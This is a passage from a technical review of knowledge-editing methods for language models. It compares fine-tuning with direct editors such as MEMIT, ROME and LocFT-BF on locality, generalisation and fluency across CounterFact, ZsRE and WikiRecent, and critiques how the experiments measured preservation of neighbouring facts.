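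A likely reason is that the model adapted to ZsRE's question format. GPT-J often gets these questions wrong, and some of its errors may come from the unusual format, in which a question runs straight into its answer. Training on thousands of examples in that format would help with other questions of the same type. The ablation fits this explanation, since prompt masking alone, with no added facts, raised locality from 21.4 to 32.9. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding random facts to the edits left ZsRE locality almost unchanged, at 32.2 against 32.7.

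Wang and colleagues also tested in-context knowledge editing (IKE), which puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt without changing any weights. Its ZsRE locality was 38.9. Because the model itself is unchanged, examples of the task must be enough to raise the score by that much. IKE handles only one edit at a time, so it is not an alternative to MEMIT here, but it is a useful check on the test.

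The gain in locality may also hide losses, because Gangadhar and Stratos, like most others who use ZsRE, count only how many answers are correct after the edit. Suppose the unedited model answers 27 of 100 unrelated questions correctly, and the edited model gets 7 of those wrong but 16 others right. Its locality rises to 36, although it has lost about a quarter of what it knew. De Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how many of the model's earlier answers stayed the same.

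Most of fine-tuning's lead on ZsRE comes from this effect. With locality held at the unedited model's 27.0, fine-tuning's edit score would be 52.3, only slightly above MEMIT's 50.7. MEMIT's locality is within half a point of the unedited model's, closer than fine-tuning's, although a similar total doesn't prove that the individual answers are the same.

Gangadhar and Stratos also tested fine-tuning on WikiRecent, which contains facts added to or changed in Wikidata after July 2022, such as Nicolaus Bergius having held the position of bishop. These edits are closer to real use than CounterFact's falsehoods. The training data for the 1,266 edits included 18,990 rewordings and 12,660 other facts. Fine-tuning scored 99.6 for efficacy and 84.6 for generalisation, with an edit score of 68.5, compared with 99.2, 80.2 and 67.3 for MEMIT.

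WikiRecent has no neighbour prompts, so Gangadhar and Stratos tested locality with random prompts from CounterFact. Most of these have no connection with the edits, and the scores hardly differ:

| Method | WikiRecent locality |
|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 45.3 |
| ROME | 46.9 |
| MEMIT | 45.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.5 |
| Neighbour-augmented fine-tuning | 45.8 |

Plain fine-tuning more than halved locality on CounterFact, but here it is within a point of the unedited model. Part of the reason may be that there were far fewer edits. Because the most destructive method does almost as well as the others, this test can't show which method best protects related facts. The WikiRecent result is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model recent facts and that the new answers carry over to other wordings.

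### One edit at a time, with similar facts

For single edits, Gangadhar and Stratos followed the original tests of ROME on GPT-2 XL, restoring the model after each edit. They replaced the random facts with the 15 most similar to each edit, which they found using Sentence-BERT, a network that turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The similar facts helped, and they suggest that fine-tuning is more sensitive to the choice of examples when there are few of them. That seems right, since 15 random facts might well include nothing about companies and their products.

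On CounterFact, fine-tuning with similar facts and rewordings scored 98.6 for efficacy, 87.3 for generalisation and 69.0 for locality. ROME scored higher on all three, with 100, 96.4 and 75.4. The 69.0 for locality was far above plain fine-tuning's 40.4, but fine-tuning on the edit alone with a limit on the size of the update reached 70.3. Adding 15 similar facts therefore preserved locality about as well as limiting the update. Combined with the rewordings, the similar facts led to much better generalisation than the limit did, at 87.3 compared with 48.7.

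On ZsRE the order was reversed, with an edit score of 51.4 for fine-tuning and 47.9 for ROME. Fine-tuning generalised better, at 99.9 against 88.1, but most of the difference in edit score came from locality, where fine-tuning scored 26.1 and ROME 24.2. This is because the edit score is a harmonic mean, which depends most on its lowest component. The unedited model also scored 24.2 on locality, so fine-tuning's higher score again doesn't measure preservation.

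Similar facts also differ slightly from neighbour facts. TextEdit's neighbours in CounterFact are all Apple products, but Sentence-BERT compares whole sentences and could just as well select a fact about a Microsoft text editor. Training on that fact may help the model distinguish between products, but it doesn't directly reinforce the answer "Apple".

### The claim that neighbours are better preserved

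Baghel and colleagues restate the claim that fine-tuning with neighbour facts preserves those facts better than direct editing does. They use it to motivate their own method, which adds a neighbour fact to the calculations of direct editors. They did not compare this method with fine-tuning, so support for the claim has to come from the original experiments.

Those experiments do not support the claim as worded. In the test with 10,000 edits, the added facts were random, and MEMIT preserved neighbours slightly better. Only the single edits used facts chosen for their similarity, and ROME was ahead by 6.4 points in that test. Fine-tuning did have the higher locality score on ZsRE, but the test questions are not about neighbours and the score does not measure preservation.

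The evidence for the claim is stronger if fine-tuning is limited to a few layers. When Gangadhar and Stratos fine-tuned only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, instead of the whole network, locality on CounterFact rose to 80.2. That is 3.3 points below the unedited model, while MEMIT is 9.8 points below it. Wang and colleagues got a similar result by applying SAUL to layers 3 to 8 alone. SAUL scored 79.7 on locality, 99.5 on efficacy and 92.4 on generalisation, beating MEMIT on every component of the edit score.

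Fine-tuning can therefore protect CounterFact's neighbours better than MEMIT does, but only if it is limited to a few early layers and includes other facts. Wang and colleagues measured a locality of only 36.8 when they fine-tuned layers 3 to 8 without added facts. In the runs that did add facts, those facts were again random, so the results provide little evidence on whether neighbours would work better.

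The choice of layers also weakens the contrast between the two approaches. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, which Meng and colleagues chose with the help of causal tracing. Fine-tuning only those layers borrows from direct editing and gives up some of the independence from architectural detail that made fine-tuning attractive. Wang and colleagues suspect that these layers suit CounterFact in particular, because Meng and colleagues used that dataset to find them. SAUL's edit score on ZsRE was 63.6 whether it trained those layers or all layers, and its score on WikiRecent was slightly higher with all layers.

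Later work has moved towards choosing the added facts more deliberately. The method in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* (2025) fine-tunes a small number of neurons and adds training data based on the relation being edited. This data is closer than random facts to what Baghel and colleagues describe.

### Damage to the model's writing

All these scores are based on the few words the model gives after a short prompt. Gangadhar and Stratos also had the edited models write longer texts, and neighbour-augmented fine-tuning did much worse there. In the test with 10,000 CounterFact edits, it lowered fluency from 622.4 to 352.0, while fluency with MEMIT was 619.9. Consistency compares the model's text about an edited subject with reference texts about things that really have the new property. If an edit moves Gazi University to Glasgow, for example, the model's text about it should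 resemble texts about organisations in Glasgow. Consistency was 5.2 for neighbour-augmented fine-tuning, 40.1 for MEMIT and 29.4 for the unedited model.

Single edits did less harm but followed the same pattern. On GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning scored lower than ROME on both fluency (557.0 versus 621.9) and consistency (15.2 versus 41.9).

When Wang and colleagues ran the method themselves, one of their edits changed the location of the Inner Circle railway line from Melbourne to Singapore. Asked to continue a sentence about the line's surroundings, the edited model wrote "Melbourne" over and over. It had not learned the new location and could no longer describe the old one. Yet the method scored 98.1 for efficacy and 71.8 for locality in their tests.

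They attribute the repetition to the loss, which covers only a few answer tokens. Each example trains the model to produce a name after a prompt, but not to continue the text after the name. The ablation by Gangadhar and Stratos is consistent with this. Fine-tuning on whole sentences left fluency at 626.1 and consistency at 31.0. Prompt masking on its own made edits more effective but reduced fluency to 563.6 and consistency to 6.1.

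The two groups' results differ on what caused the rest of the loss in fluency. For Gangadhar and Stratos, adding rewordings barely changed fluency, but adding random facts lowered it from 550.7 to 352.0. For Wang and colleagues, rewordings lowered it from 452.1 to 190.9, and random facts only to 379.0. They blame the unnatural openings, which is plausible for their runs but does not explain the earlier result. The results may differ because one group used LoRA and the other trained every layer.

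SAUL repairs much of this damage. It joins each edit to a random fact, so the model has to continue with a complete sentence after the new answer. Its fluency was 600.7. Its consistency was 31.0, slightly above the unedited model's 29.4 but well below MEMIT's 40.1. In the railway example, the model edited with SAUL described residential areas and then stated that the line was in Singapore. SAUL's locality was also a little higher than that of separate training examples, so on these tests the repair did not worsen the preservation of neighbour facts.

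The damage matters for related knowledge because people mostly use these models to write, not to rank two possible next words. Knowledge that a model can no longer express in a paragraph is of little use to them, however well the model does on neighbour prompts. Gangadhar and Stratos limited their aim to the edit score and wrote that neither their method nor existing mass editors could preserve a model's general capabilities. AlphaEdit, which appeared later in 2024, made the claim about mass editors less certain, at least for a few thousand edits.

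### Are the added facts true?

Gangadhar and Stratos illustrate the facts they add with the sentence "Haines Borough is within Nevada". This is false, since the borough's website describes it as an Alaskan community. If *R* is meant to contain facts that editing should leave unchanged, the sentence should have ended with "Alaska".

The structure of the dataset could have caused the mistake. Every CounterFact record contains a statement with two possible endings, the true one and the false one that an editing method has to teach the model, so someone who takes a "fact" from a record could pick either. The neighbour prompts in the same record have only true answers.

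If the added facts had false endings, the method would be quite different from the one described, because the model would be learning up to 200,000 more false statements alongside the 10,000 edits. The gain in locality would then have to come from something other than practising what the model already knew, perhaps from learning to attach each answer to a particular subject.

The added facts seem to have been mostly true. Wang and colleagues, who worked with the released data, call them "random true facts". In the WikiRecent experiment, Gangadhar and Stratos took the added facts from CounterFact's neighbour prompts, which have true answers. On CounterFact, a model trained on 10,000 false statements and their rewordings preferred the true answer on only 38.0% of neighbour prompts. Training on the added facts as well raised that to 72.0%, an increase that more false statements of the same kind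 would hardly have produced but true ones could well have.

The Haines Borough sentence is therefore probably a slip in the choice of example, or one of a minority of false facts in the set. Even a minority would matter to anyone who reuses the data to correct a real model, because each false fact is an unintended edit. The locality test would not reveal these edits, because Gangadhar and Stratos kept the added facts separate from the test facts.

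## Whether the benefit comes from the added facts or from fine-tuning

Neighbour-augmented fine-tuning differs from MEMIT both in changing the weights by gradient descent and in training on facts that should stay the same. Comparing only these two methods can't show which difference accounts for any benefit. To find out, researchers would need to test fine-tuning and direct editing, each with and without the added facts, on the same model and edits.

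The table gives the locality scores available for GPT-J on CounterFact. The figures for 10,000 edits come from Gangadhar and Stratos, who reused Meng and colleagues' result for MEMIT, and those for 960 edits come from Baghel and colleagues.

| | Without added facts | With added facts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing (MEMIT) | 73.7 (10,000 edits); 63 (960 edits) | Not tested (10,000 edits); 81 (960 edits) |
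| Fine-tuning | 38.0 (10,000 edits); not tested (960 edits) | 72.0 (10,000 edits); not tested (960 edits) |

Neither experiment covers all four cells, and the figures can't be pooled because Gangadhar and Stratos report success, while Baghel and colleagues report accuracy, which is a stricter measure. Still, added facts improved locality in both rows, so the benefit is not limited to fine-tuning.

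### Adding a neighbour to a direct edit

Before computing a weight update, MEMIT and PMET search for the change, δ, that the subject's vector needs. (PMET searches for separate attention and feed-forward outputs, but the principle is the same.) Baghel and colleagues alter only this search. For the TextEdit example, they minimise

−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*("Nintendo" | *xᵢ*, δ) + *D* − log *p*("Apple" | *x̃*, δ)

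The first two terms come from the original method. The first averages over *n* random openings. The second, *D*, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another) that limits changes in what the model predicts after the subject's name alone. The last term is new, and *x̃* is the prompt for one neighbour, "Macintosh File System, a product of".

The new term penalises δ if adding it while the model reads the neighbour's prompt would make "Apple" unlikely. Suppose one candidate for δ gives "Nintendo" a probability of 0.9 for TextEdit but leaves "Apple" at 0.1 for the file system. Ignoring *D*, its loss is 0.1 + 2.3 = 2.4. Another candidate gives 0.8 and 0.6, for a loss of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The search prefers the second candidate, although its edit is slightly weaker. (All these probabilities are invented.)

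The weight update still uses the same formula, so TextEdit's change may spill over to the file system as much as before. The aim is to make that spillover less harmful. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the added facts shape the weight changes themselves. A closer equivalent in MEMIT would also include the neighbours' keys among those whose outputs the weight update must preserve.

### What one neighbour changed

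Baghel and colleagues combine the neighbour term with repeated editing, because a single round often leaves an edit incomplete. After each round, they compare the average perplexity of the new answer in the edited model with its average under the ideal δ. For a single token, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability, so 1 means certainty. They stop when the two averages differ by no more than 1, or after ten rounds.

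The table gives the accuracy scores at the stopping point, or after the tenth round if editing never met the criterion.

| Model and editor | Neighbour | Rounds | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | No | 4 | 99 | 38 | 52 | 54 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | Yes | 4 | 99 | 36 | 86 | 60 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | No | 8 | 99 | 31 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | Yes | 9 | 98 | 29 | 85 | 53 |
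| GPT-J, MEMIT | No | 2 | 99 | 79 | 63 | 78 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | Yes | 2 | 99 | 75 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-J, PMET | No | 1 | 99 | 72 | 65 | 76 |
| GPT-J, PMET | Yes | 6 | 98 | 69 | 80 | 81 |
| Llama-2, PMET | No | 3 | 96 | 72 | 70 | 78 |
| Llama-2, PMET | Yes | 10 | 62 | 47 | 26 | 40 |

On the two GPT models, adding one neighbouring fact per edit raised locality by 15 to 34 points and lowered generalisation by 2 to 4 points. Baghel and colleagues say in their abstract that unwanted changes fell by up to 6 points, but this figure appears to be the gain in edit score.

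A weaker edit would also disturb fewer neighbours, so the comparison has to account for edit strength. In ordinary runs of PMET on GPT-2 XL, only 21.7% of the edits had succeeded after one round, and locality was 91.7. After ten rounds, efficacy had risen to 99.3 and locality had fallen to 75.3. MEMIT with a neighbour shows some of the same effect in its first round, when efficacy on GPT-2 XL was 78 with the neighbour and 87 without it.

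Most of the gain in locality remains when edits with and without a neighbouring fact are equally strong. After one round of PMET on GPT-J, efficacy was 99 and generalisation 72 in both cases, but locality was 75 with a neighbour and 65 without. After two rounds of MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, adding a neighbour changed efficacy and generalisation by no more than a point each, but locality was 82 with a neighbour and 51 without. These comparisons are the best evidence that added facts help direct editing.

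The Llama-2 result compares three rounds of editing with ten, which makes the failure less clear-cut than it looks. After two rounds, PMET with a neighbour scored 96, 75 and 73 for efficacy, generalisation and locality, compared with 96, 72 and 71 without one. The perplexity difference was 1.84, slightly too large for editing to stop. It fell to 1.23 in the fourth round, then jumped to 185 in the fifth. By the tenth round, the model's perplexity on samples of ordinary text had risen from about 30 to 1,414, so the damage went well beyond neighbour facts.

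Stopping after two rounds would have produced a small gain instead of the collapse. But the neighbour term probably contributed to the instability, because PMET without that term met the stopping criterion in the third round and still had a locality of 71 after five. Choosing the second round after seeing the results would also give the method an unfair advantage, unless the stopping rule came from other data.

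Baghel and colleagues also put random openings in front of the neighbour prompts, as the editing methods already do with the edited prompt. For GPT-2 XL, this lowered locality from 86 to 84 with MEMIT and from 85 to 84 with PMET, and raised generalisation by one point with both. The openings therefore matter much less than including neighbour prompts at all.

### How the choice of test facts affects the scores

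These scores come from a small and unusual part of CounterFact. Baghel and colleagues first removed neighbours for which the unedited model did not give the dataset's answer. They then kept only edits with at least two remaining neighbours, so that one could be used in the edit and the rest could test it. This left 739 edits for GPT-2 XL, 960 for GPT-J and 1,340 for Llama-2, from a dataset of roughly 20,000 facts. They could not use ZsRE because it has only one preservation question per edit.

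The filter gives a clear baseline, because the unedited model gets every remaining neighbour right. (For Llama-2, the published baseline is 59.7, but that row repeats the ZsRE results and is probably a copying error.) The filter also makes the test harder in one respect, because every remaining neighbour has the edit's old answer. An edit that pushes the model away from "Apple" could therefore change its answers for all of them. In the main experiments, the answer to preserve was whatever the model had said before the edit, which need not have been the edit's old answer. Four rounds of ordinary MEMIT on GPT-2 XL left locality at 68.7 in those experiments but only 52 on the filtered facts.

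In another respect, the test favours the new method. The neighbouring facts in the edit and the test come from the same record and share a relation and an old answer. If the edit includes "Macintosh File System, a product of Apple", the test facts are about other Apple products. None of the test facts appear in the edit, so the gain does not come from memorising answers, but the method only has to protect facts closely related to the one in the edit. Gangadhar and Stratos's random facts need not be related to the test facts in this way.

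The scores therefore can't be compared with those in other tables. MEMIT's 81 with a neighbour is not evidence that it beats fine-tuning's 72.0, because the edits, neighbours and scoring all differ. The 18-point gain also can't be added to MEMIT's 73.7 in the larger test. The total would be 91.7, well above the unedited model's 83.5.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with unrelated facts. An extra term for any fact might help by ruling out the most disruptive values of δ. The size of the gain makes a real neighbour effect plausible, but establishing it would require running the same search with a random fact in place of the neighbour.

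### Separating the added facts from other choices in fine-tuning

With fine-tuning, the effect of the added facts is easier to separate from the effects of other choices. Gangadhar and Stratos ran their method on GPT-J with and without random facts, first across the whole network and then only in layers 3 to 5. All four runs in the table include rewordings.

| Layers trained | Locality without added facts | Locality with random facts |
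|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 38.0 | 72.0 |
| Layers 3 to 5 | 54.2 | 80.2 |

Restricting which layers were trained raised locality by 16.2 points without added facts. Adding facts while training the whole network raised it by 34.0 points, and making both changes raised it by 42.2. The added facts made the larger difference, but the effect of fine-tuning on other knowledge also depends on which layers are trained.

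The rows also differ in that the whole-network runs used LoRA and the restricted runs did not. LoRA probably does not explain the gap, because in a separate test on GPT-2 XL, locality was 74.3 with LoRA and 74.4 when Gangadhar and Stratos trained all the weights directly. Full training generalised better, at 91.2 against 86.5, and raised the edit score from 85.4 to 86.9, so the method's success did not come from LoRA's small adapter matrices.

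The GPT-2 XL results from the same test are stronger evidence than the GPT-J results that fine-tuning preserves neighbours. Fine-tuning with added facts scored about 4.5 points higher on locality than MEMIT, which scored 69.8, even though the fine-tuning was not restricted to early layers. It also succeeded on 98.8% of edits, compared with 79.9% for MEMIT. But MEMIT received no added facts, so the results still do not show that gradient descent itself was better.

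Adding the random facts also more than doubled the training set, so the runs with added facts may have used more computation. This is unlikely to explain the gain in locality, because further training on the edits alone would not teach the model to restore its answers about neighbouring facts. It does matter when comparing how much computation each method needs. The full method took 2 to 2.5 hours on eight GPUs, or 16 to 20 GPU-hours.

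Fine-tuning's poor record may also have other causes. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes it partly to flaws in earlier implementations. Its method, LocFT-BF, which trains selected parts of the network, outperforms leading editors and scales to 100,000 edits and models with 72 billion parameters. A fair comparison therefore needs a well-run version of fine-tuning both with and without the added facts.

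### An editor that added facts did not help

Gangadhar and Stratos also tried giving added facts to an existing editor, SWEA. For each edited subject, SWEA stores altered embeddings (the vectors that represent words when they enter the network). It uses them only when a prompt contains that subject, so the model handles other prompts as before.

Gangadhar and Stratos added 10,661 random facts with different subjects and computed embeddings for those subjects too. For the 392 subjects that appeared in both the edits and the added facts, they kept only the embeddings for the edit. On GPT-J, locality rose from 79.0 to 79.4, within the margin of error, and generalisation fell from 98.1 to 97.7. They concluded that an editor that has access to the subject does not need added facts to improve locality.

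This conclusion is too broad. In SWEA, adding a fact about the iPhone creates an entry for the iPhone. It does not change the entry for TextEdit or affect a test prompt about the Macintosh File System. Adding random facts could hardly have protected the test neighbours, so the editor's design largely explains the lack of improvement.

MEMIT also requires the subject's name, but its altered matrices process every prompt. In Baghel and colleagues' experiments, adding a neighbouring fact reduced MEMIT's spillover. SWEA doesn't need added facts because its edit switches off for other subjects. SWEA is therefore evidence against a rule that added facts help every editor, but it doesn't supply the MEMIT result missing from the table.

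Even SWEA's locality is 4.5 points below the unedited model's. With thousands of edits, one record's neighbour may be another record's edited subject, so a correct edit could count as damage. The 392 overlaps with the random facts suggest that this can happen, but they don't show how often it happened in the test.

### Related facts and selected neurons

Neither SWEA nor the random facts used for mass edits test fine-tuning on related facts specifically. *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* comes closer with TNF-DA, a method that combines training on related facts with neuron selection. Here, a neuron is one of the intermediate values inside a feed-forward block, together with its input and output weights.

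The method finds important neurons with a finer version of causal tracing, which adds noise to the whole prompt and restores one neuron at a time. In GPT-2 models, about 1% of neurons contributed strongly to a given fact. Facts with the same relation often shared these neurons. In the smallest GPT-2, the most frequently shared neuron was important for an average of 99.4% of the facts with a given relation. Training the neurons for TextEdit's maker is therefore likely to affect what the model recalls about the makers of other products.

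TNF-DA trains only these neurons. To protect other facts, it takes prompts with the same relation but random subjects and adds this penalty to the loss for the edit:

α × KL(edited model's predictions, original model's predictions)

The weight α sets how much preservation counts. The penalty keeps the model's earlier predictions, right or wrong, so it doesn't require the true answers.

Tests on GPT-2 XL compared the full method with versions that used random neurons or random added data. The tests used about 2,000 CounterFact edits, all replacing facts already stored in the model.

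| Neurons trained | Added data | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Same relation | 98.5 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| Selected | Random | 98.5 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
| Random | Same relation | 94.5 | 66.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | None | 96.8 | 70.0 | 30.7 |

With the same selected neurons and nearly equal edits, adding related data raised locality by 22.5 points over adding random data. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of added facts matters. But related data barely helped when the trained neurons were random, with locality at 32.1 against 30.7 for plain fine-tuning. The effects of the added facts and the choice of weights seem to depend on each other, though measuring this properly would require a run with random neurons and no added data.

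That pattern contrasts with whole-network training on GPT-J, where adding random facts alone produced a large gain. A small random set of neurons may be too limited to learn an edit and preserve neighbouring facts at once. The two experiments also differ in model, number of facts and loss, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

TNF-DA, which combines selected neurons with training on related facts, did not achieve better locality than direct editing. ROME received no neighbour facts, yet it scored 99.6 for efficacy, 95.1 for generalisation and 80.5 for locality, beating TNF-DA on all three, though not always by much. MEMIT and PMET reached higher locality, at 96.0 and 90.0, but made weaker edits, with generalisation below 79. ROME's strong result suggests that the tests made edits one at a time, so the result may not hold for large batches.

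### The missing experiment

It is still unknown whether fine-tuning or direct editing preserves more related knowledge when both have the same facts. An experimenter could test this by running every cell of the first table on one model and one set of edits, adding a version with random facts to each row. Both rows would use the same edits, rewordings, added facts and test neighbours. Some of the test neighbours should have old answers that never appear in the added data. Otherwise, a model could score well just because it had practised answering "Apple".

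Giving both methods the same facts does not make the comparison fair if MEMIT uses them only to choose δ. The experiment should also include a version of MEMIT whose weight update is designed to preserve the outputs for neighbouring facts. Fine-tuning should change only the matrices that MEMIT changes, with a separate run on the whole network to measure the effect of that restriction. Each method should have the same computing budget, including the time spent choosing its settings.

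The comparison should also control for edit strength. Running each method once at its default settings would repeat the problem in the TNF-DA comparison, where MEMIT disturbed fewer neighbours but also taught the edits less well. It would be better to run every method at several strengths and compare locality at matched levels of efficacy and generalisation, for example 98 for efficacy and 90 for generalisation. If a method cannot reach those levels, its locality at a weaker setting should not count as an advantage.

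If the gap between the rows disappeared when both methods had neighbour facts, the added facts would explain fine-tuning's apparent advantage. If fine-tuning still had higher locality at the same edit strength, gradient descent would explain part of the advantage. The comparison should use the final scores, not just the gain from adding facts, because fine-tuning starts much lower.

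## How fine-tuning is run and what its loss preserves

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights step by step, so its side effects depend on the order of the training examples and on what the loss rewards. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, by Wanli Yang and colleagues, deals mainly with the order. They examined the code behind earlier comparisons and concluded that fine-tuning had performed badly because researchers ran it in an unusual way, not because it is unsuited to editing.

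### One edit to completion, or all the edits in turn

Suppose there are 1,000 edits to make, starting with the TextEdit one. In the code that Yang and colleagues examined, the program takes repeated gradient steps on that edit until the model has learned it, then moves on to the second and never returns to the first. They call this order depth-first. Ordinary training is breadth-first, which means the program makes repeated passes, called epochs, through all 1,000 edits and shuffles them between passes. It also groups the examples into mini-batches, averages their gradients and takes one step per batch.

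In depth-first training, the other 999 edits change the same weights after the model has learned about TextEdit, and the loss no longer measures whether it still answers "Nintendo". In breadth-first training, forgetting that answer raises the loss in the next epoch, and the following steps restore the answer. The facts added by Gangadhar and Stratos protect neighbours in the same way, but breadth-first training repeats only the edits themselves. The Macintosh File System appears in neither kind of run, so a better training order gives reason to expect edits, but not neighbours, to survive.

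Yang and colleagues tested the effect of order alone by keeping the batch size at one and leaving the other settings unchanged. In the table, FT-M trains one feed-forward layer on the whole answer, with the prompt masked. AdaLoRA is a form of LoRA that gives more of its trainable parameters to the matrices that matter most. The figures are for Llama 3, which scored 57.3 on general ability before editing.

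| Method and dataset | Order | Efficacy | Generalisation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, ZsRE | Depth-first | 75.3 | 67.2 | 28.3 |
| FT-M, ZsRE | Breadth-first | 99.7 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| FT-M, CounterFact | Depth-first | 80.0 | 52.6 | 29.9 |
| FT-M, CounterFact | Breadth-first | 99.9 | 75.1 | 30.9 |
| AdaLoRA, ZsRE | Depth-first | 3.8 | 3.3 | 44.8 |
| AdaLoRA, ZsRE | Breadth-first | 90.5 | 69.7 | 49.9 |
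| AdaLoRA, CounterFact | Depth-first | 8.4 | 6.1 | 49.9 |
| AdaLoRA, CounterFact | Breadth-first | 96.3 | 44.1 | 39.3 |

The order made a large difference to whether the edits lasted. Yang and colleagues also divided 1,000 ZsRE edits into five equal groups and tracked each one. After depth-first training with FT-M, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. After five breadth-first epochs, it did so for 97% to 99% of each group. Changing the order didn't help FT-L, which takes its training signal from a single token position and stayed close to zero in both orders.

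General ability did not recover in the same way. It remained far below 57.3 in every row, and with AdaLoRA on CounterFact it fell by more than ten points when the order changed. Larger batches helped much more, particularly with FT-M, though generalisation fell slightly. Yang and colleagues say this is because gradients computed from one example are unstable. But a batch of 100 also means a hundredth as many steps per epoch, so if the learning rate stays the same, the weights may move less.

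Breadth-first training requires having all the edits available at once, which seems to defeat the purpose of sequential editing. Yang and colleagues suggest either adding each new edit to the accumulated set and training again, or saving up new edits and training on them in small batches. At their reported 0.27 seconds per edit, going through 3,000 ZsRE edits on Llama 3 takes about 14 minutes, so retraining is fast enough to be realistic. But retraining makes the comparison with AlphaEdit uneven, because AlphaEdit processes each batch once and has to preserve the earlier edits without processing them again.

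Their criticism also doesn't apply to every earlier study. Gangadhar and Stratos had already trained on all their edits in one run, and they still found severe damage to neighbouring facts when they added no extra facts to the training data.

### Which weights to train

Earlier fine-tuning baselines also trained the same layer that direct editing methods changed. Yang and colleagues searched for a better choice by training each part of the network separately on 1,000 ZsRE edits. For each layer, they tried training the whole layer, the attention block, the feed-forward block, and each of the two main feed-forward matrices alone (the one that expands the vector and the one that maps it back). Testing these five options in each of Llama 3's 32 layers took 160 runs.

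The model learned the edits almost perfectly in nearly every part of the network where fine-tuning was applied. Hase and colleagues similarly found that direct edits could succeed in layers that causal tracing did not pick out. Generalisation was highest when early layers, around 3 to 8, were tuned, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. It also improved when more of the layer could change. General ability was better preserved when fine-tuning was limited to single matrices or applied to later layers.

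When these two aims conflicted, Yang and colleagues put general ability first, reasoning that they could repair generalisation later by adding rewordings. For Llama 3 they chose the second feed-forward matrix in layer 22. ROME edits the same kind of matrix, but in a much earlier layer. For Qwen2.5-7B they chose the second feed-forward matrix in layer 6, and for Mistral-7B all of layer 23. They named the method LocFT-BF, for localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline.

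A later comparison confirms that restricting training to the chosen matrix matters. Training every weight of Llama 3 on 3,000 CounterFact edits gave a generalisation score of 95.1 but reduced general ability from 57.3 to 31.5. Training only the chosen matrix with the same software gave 71.5 for generalisation and 56.6 for general ability.

The search did not measure locality, and a layer that works well for translation and arithmetic may not work well for preserving neighbouring facts. Earlier evidence suggests a different choice. On GPT-J, Gangadhar and Stratos best preserved CounterFact's neighbouring facts by training layers 3 to 5, near the start of the network.

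### LocFT-BF at 3,000 and 100,000 edits

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, making 3,000 edits for each combination. The third dataset, WikiBigEdit, contains real facts from Wikipedia. LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy in all nine combinations, beating the next best method by an average of 33.7 points. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.

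| Dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 |
| ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 71.9 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |
| CounterFact | LocFT-BF with random openings | 99.6 | 50.9 | 57.0 |

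LocFT-BF generalised less well than the direct editors on CounterFact, where many test prompts put irrelevant text before the edited sentence. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use random openings when computing an edit, which prepares the model for such prompts. Giving LocFT-BF five such openings per edit raised its generalisation above theirs without harming general ability. This is the part of Gangadhar and Stratos's recipe that improves generalisation. Yang and colleagues did not add the other part, the facts that should stay the same.

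As the number of ZsRE edits to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-7B increased to 100,000, LocFT-BF's efficacy stayed nearly perfect and the models kept their general ability, though generalisation declined. RLEdit and UltraEdit, the two competing methods that best preserved general ability at 3,000 edits, lost it rapidly after about 20,000. LocFT-BF also worked on larger models. After 1,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, efficacy was about 99 and general ability was within about a point of the unedited model's.

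These results show that fine-tuning can teach a model a very large number of facts while keeping it competent. They don't show that neighbouring facts survive, because Yang and colleagues replaced locality with general ability, which they consider a more direct and rigorous check on unrelated knowledge. Their measure averages five tests: school mathematics, MMLU, questions typed into Google, the sentiment of film reviews, and translation from German. A model could do well on all five and still get neighbouring facts wrong, such as by naming Nintendo as the maker of the Macintosh File System.

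### What happened to the neighbours

In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 edits with LocFT-BF, using its official code and published settings, and compared it with direct editors and their own fine-tuning method, also called KLOD. Their locality score is the percentage of answer tokens for which the edited model's top prediction matches the unedited model's, so the unedited model scores 100. Unlike with the usual ZsRE score, the edited model can't score higher by answering the questions better than the unedited model. During scoring, they supplied the correct preceding tokens of each answer (teacher forcing).

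The table gives the results for Llama 3. UltraEdit computes its updates by linear algebra, without requiring the subject of the fact to be identified. OVERTONE is another fine-tuning loss.

| Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact locality | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE generalisation | ZsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.33 | 59.40 | 15.80 | 83.41 | 74.78 | 36.10 |
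| UltraEdit | 35.85 | 18.80 | 6.38 | 63.45 | 56.23 | 35.21 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 99.93 | 89.21 | 51.24 |
| OVERTONE | 99.80 | 58.12 | 1.83 | 99.93 | 88.41 | 51.00 |
| KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 99.89 | 86.85 | 86.47 |

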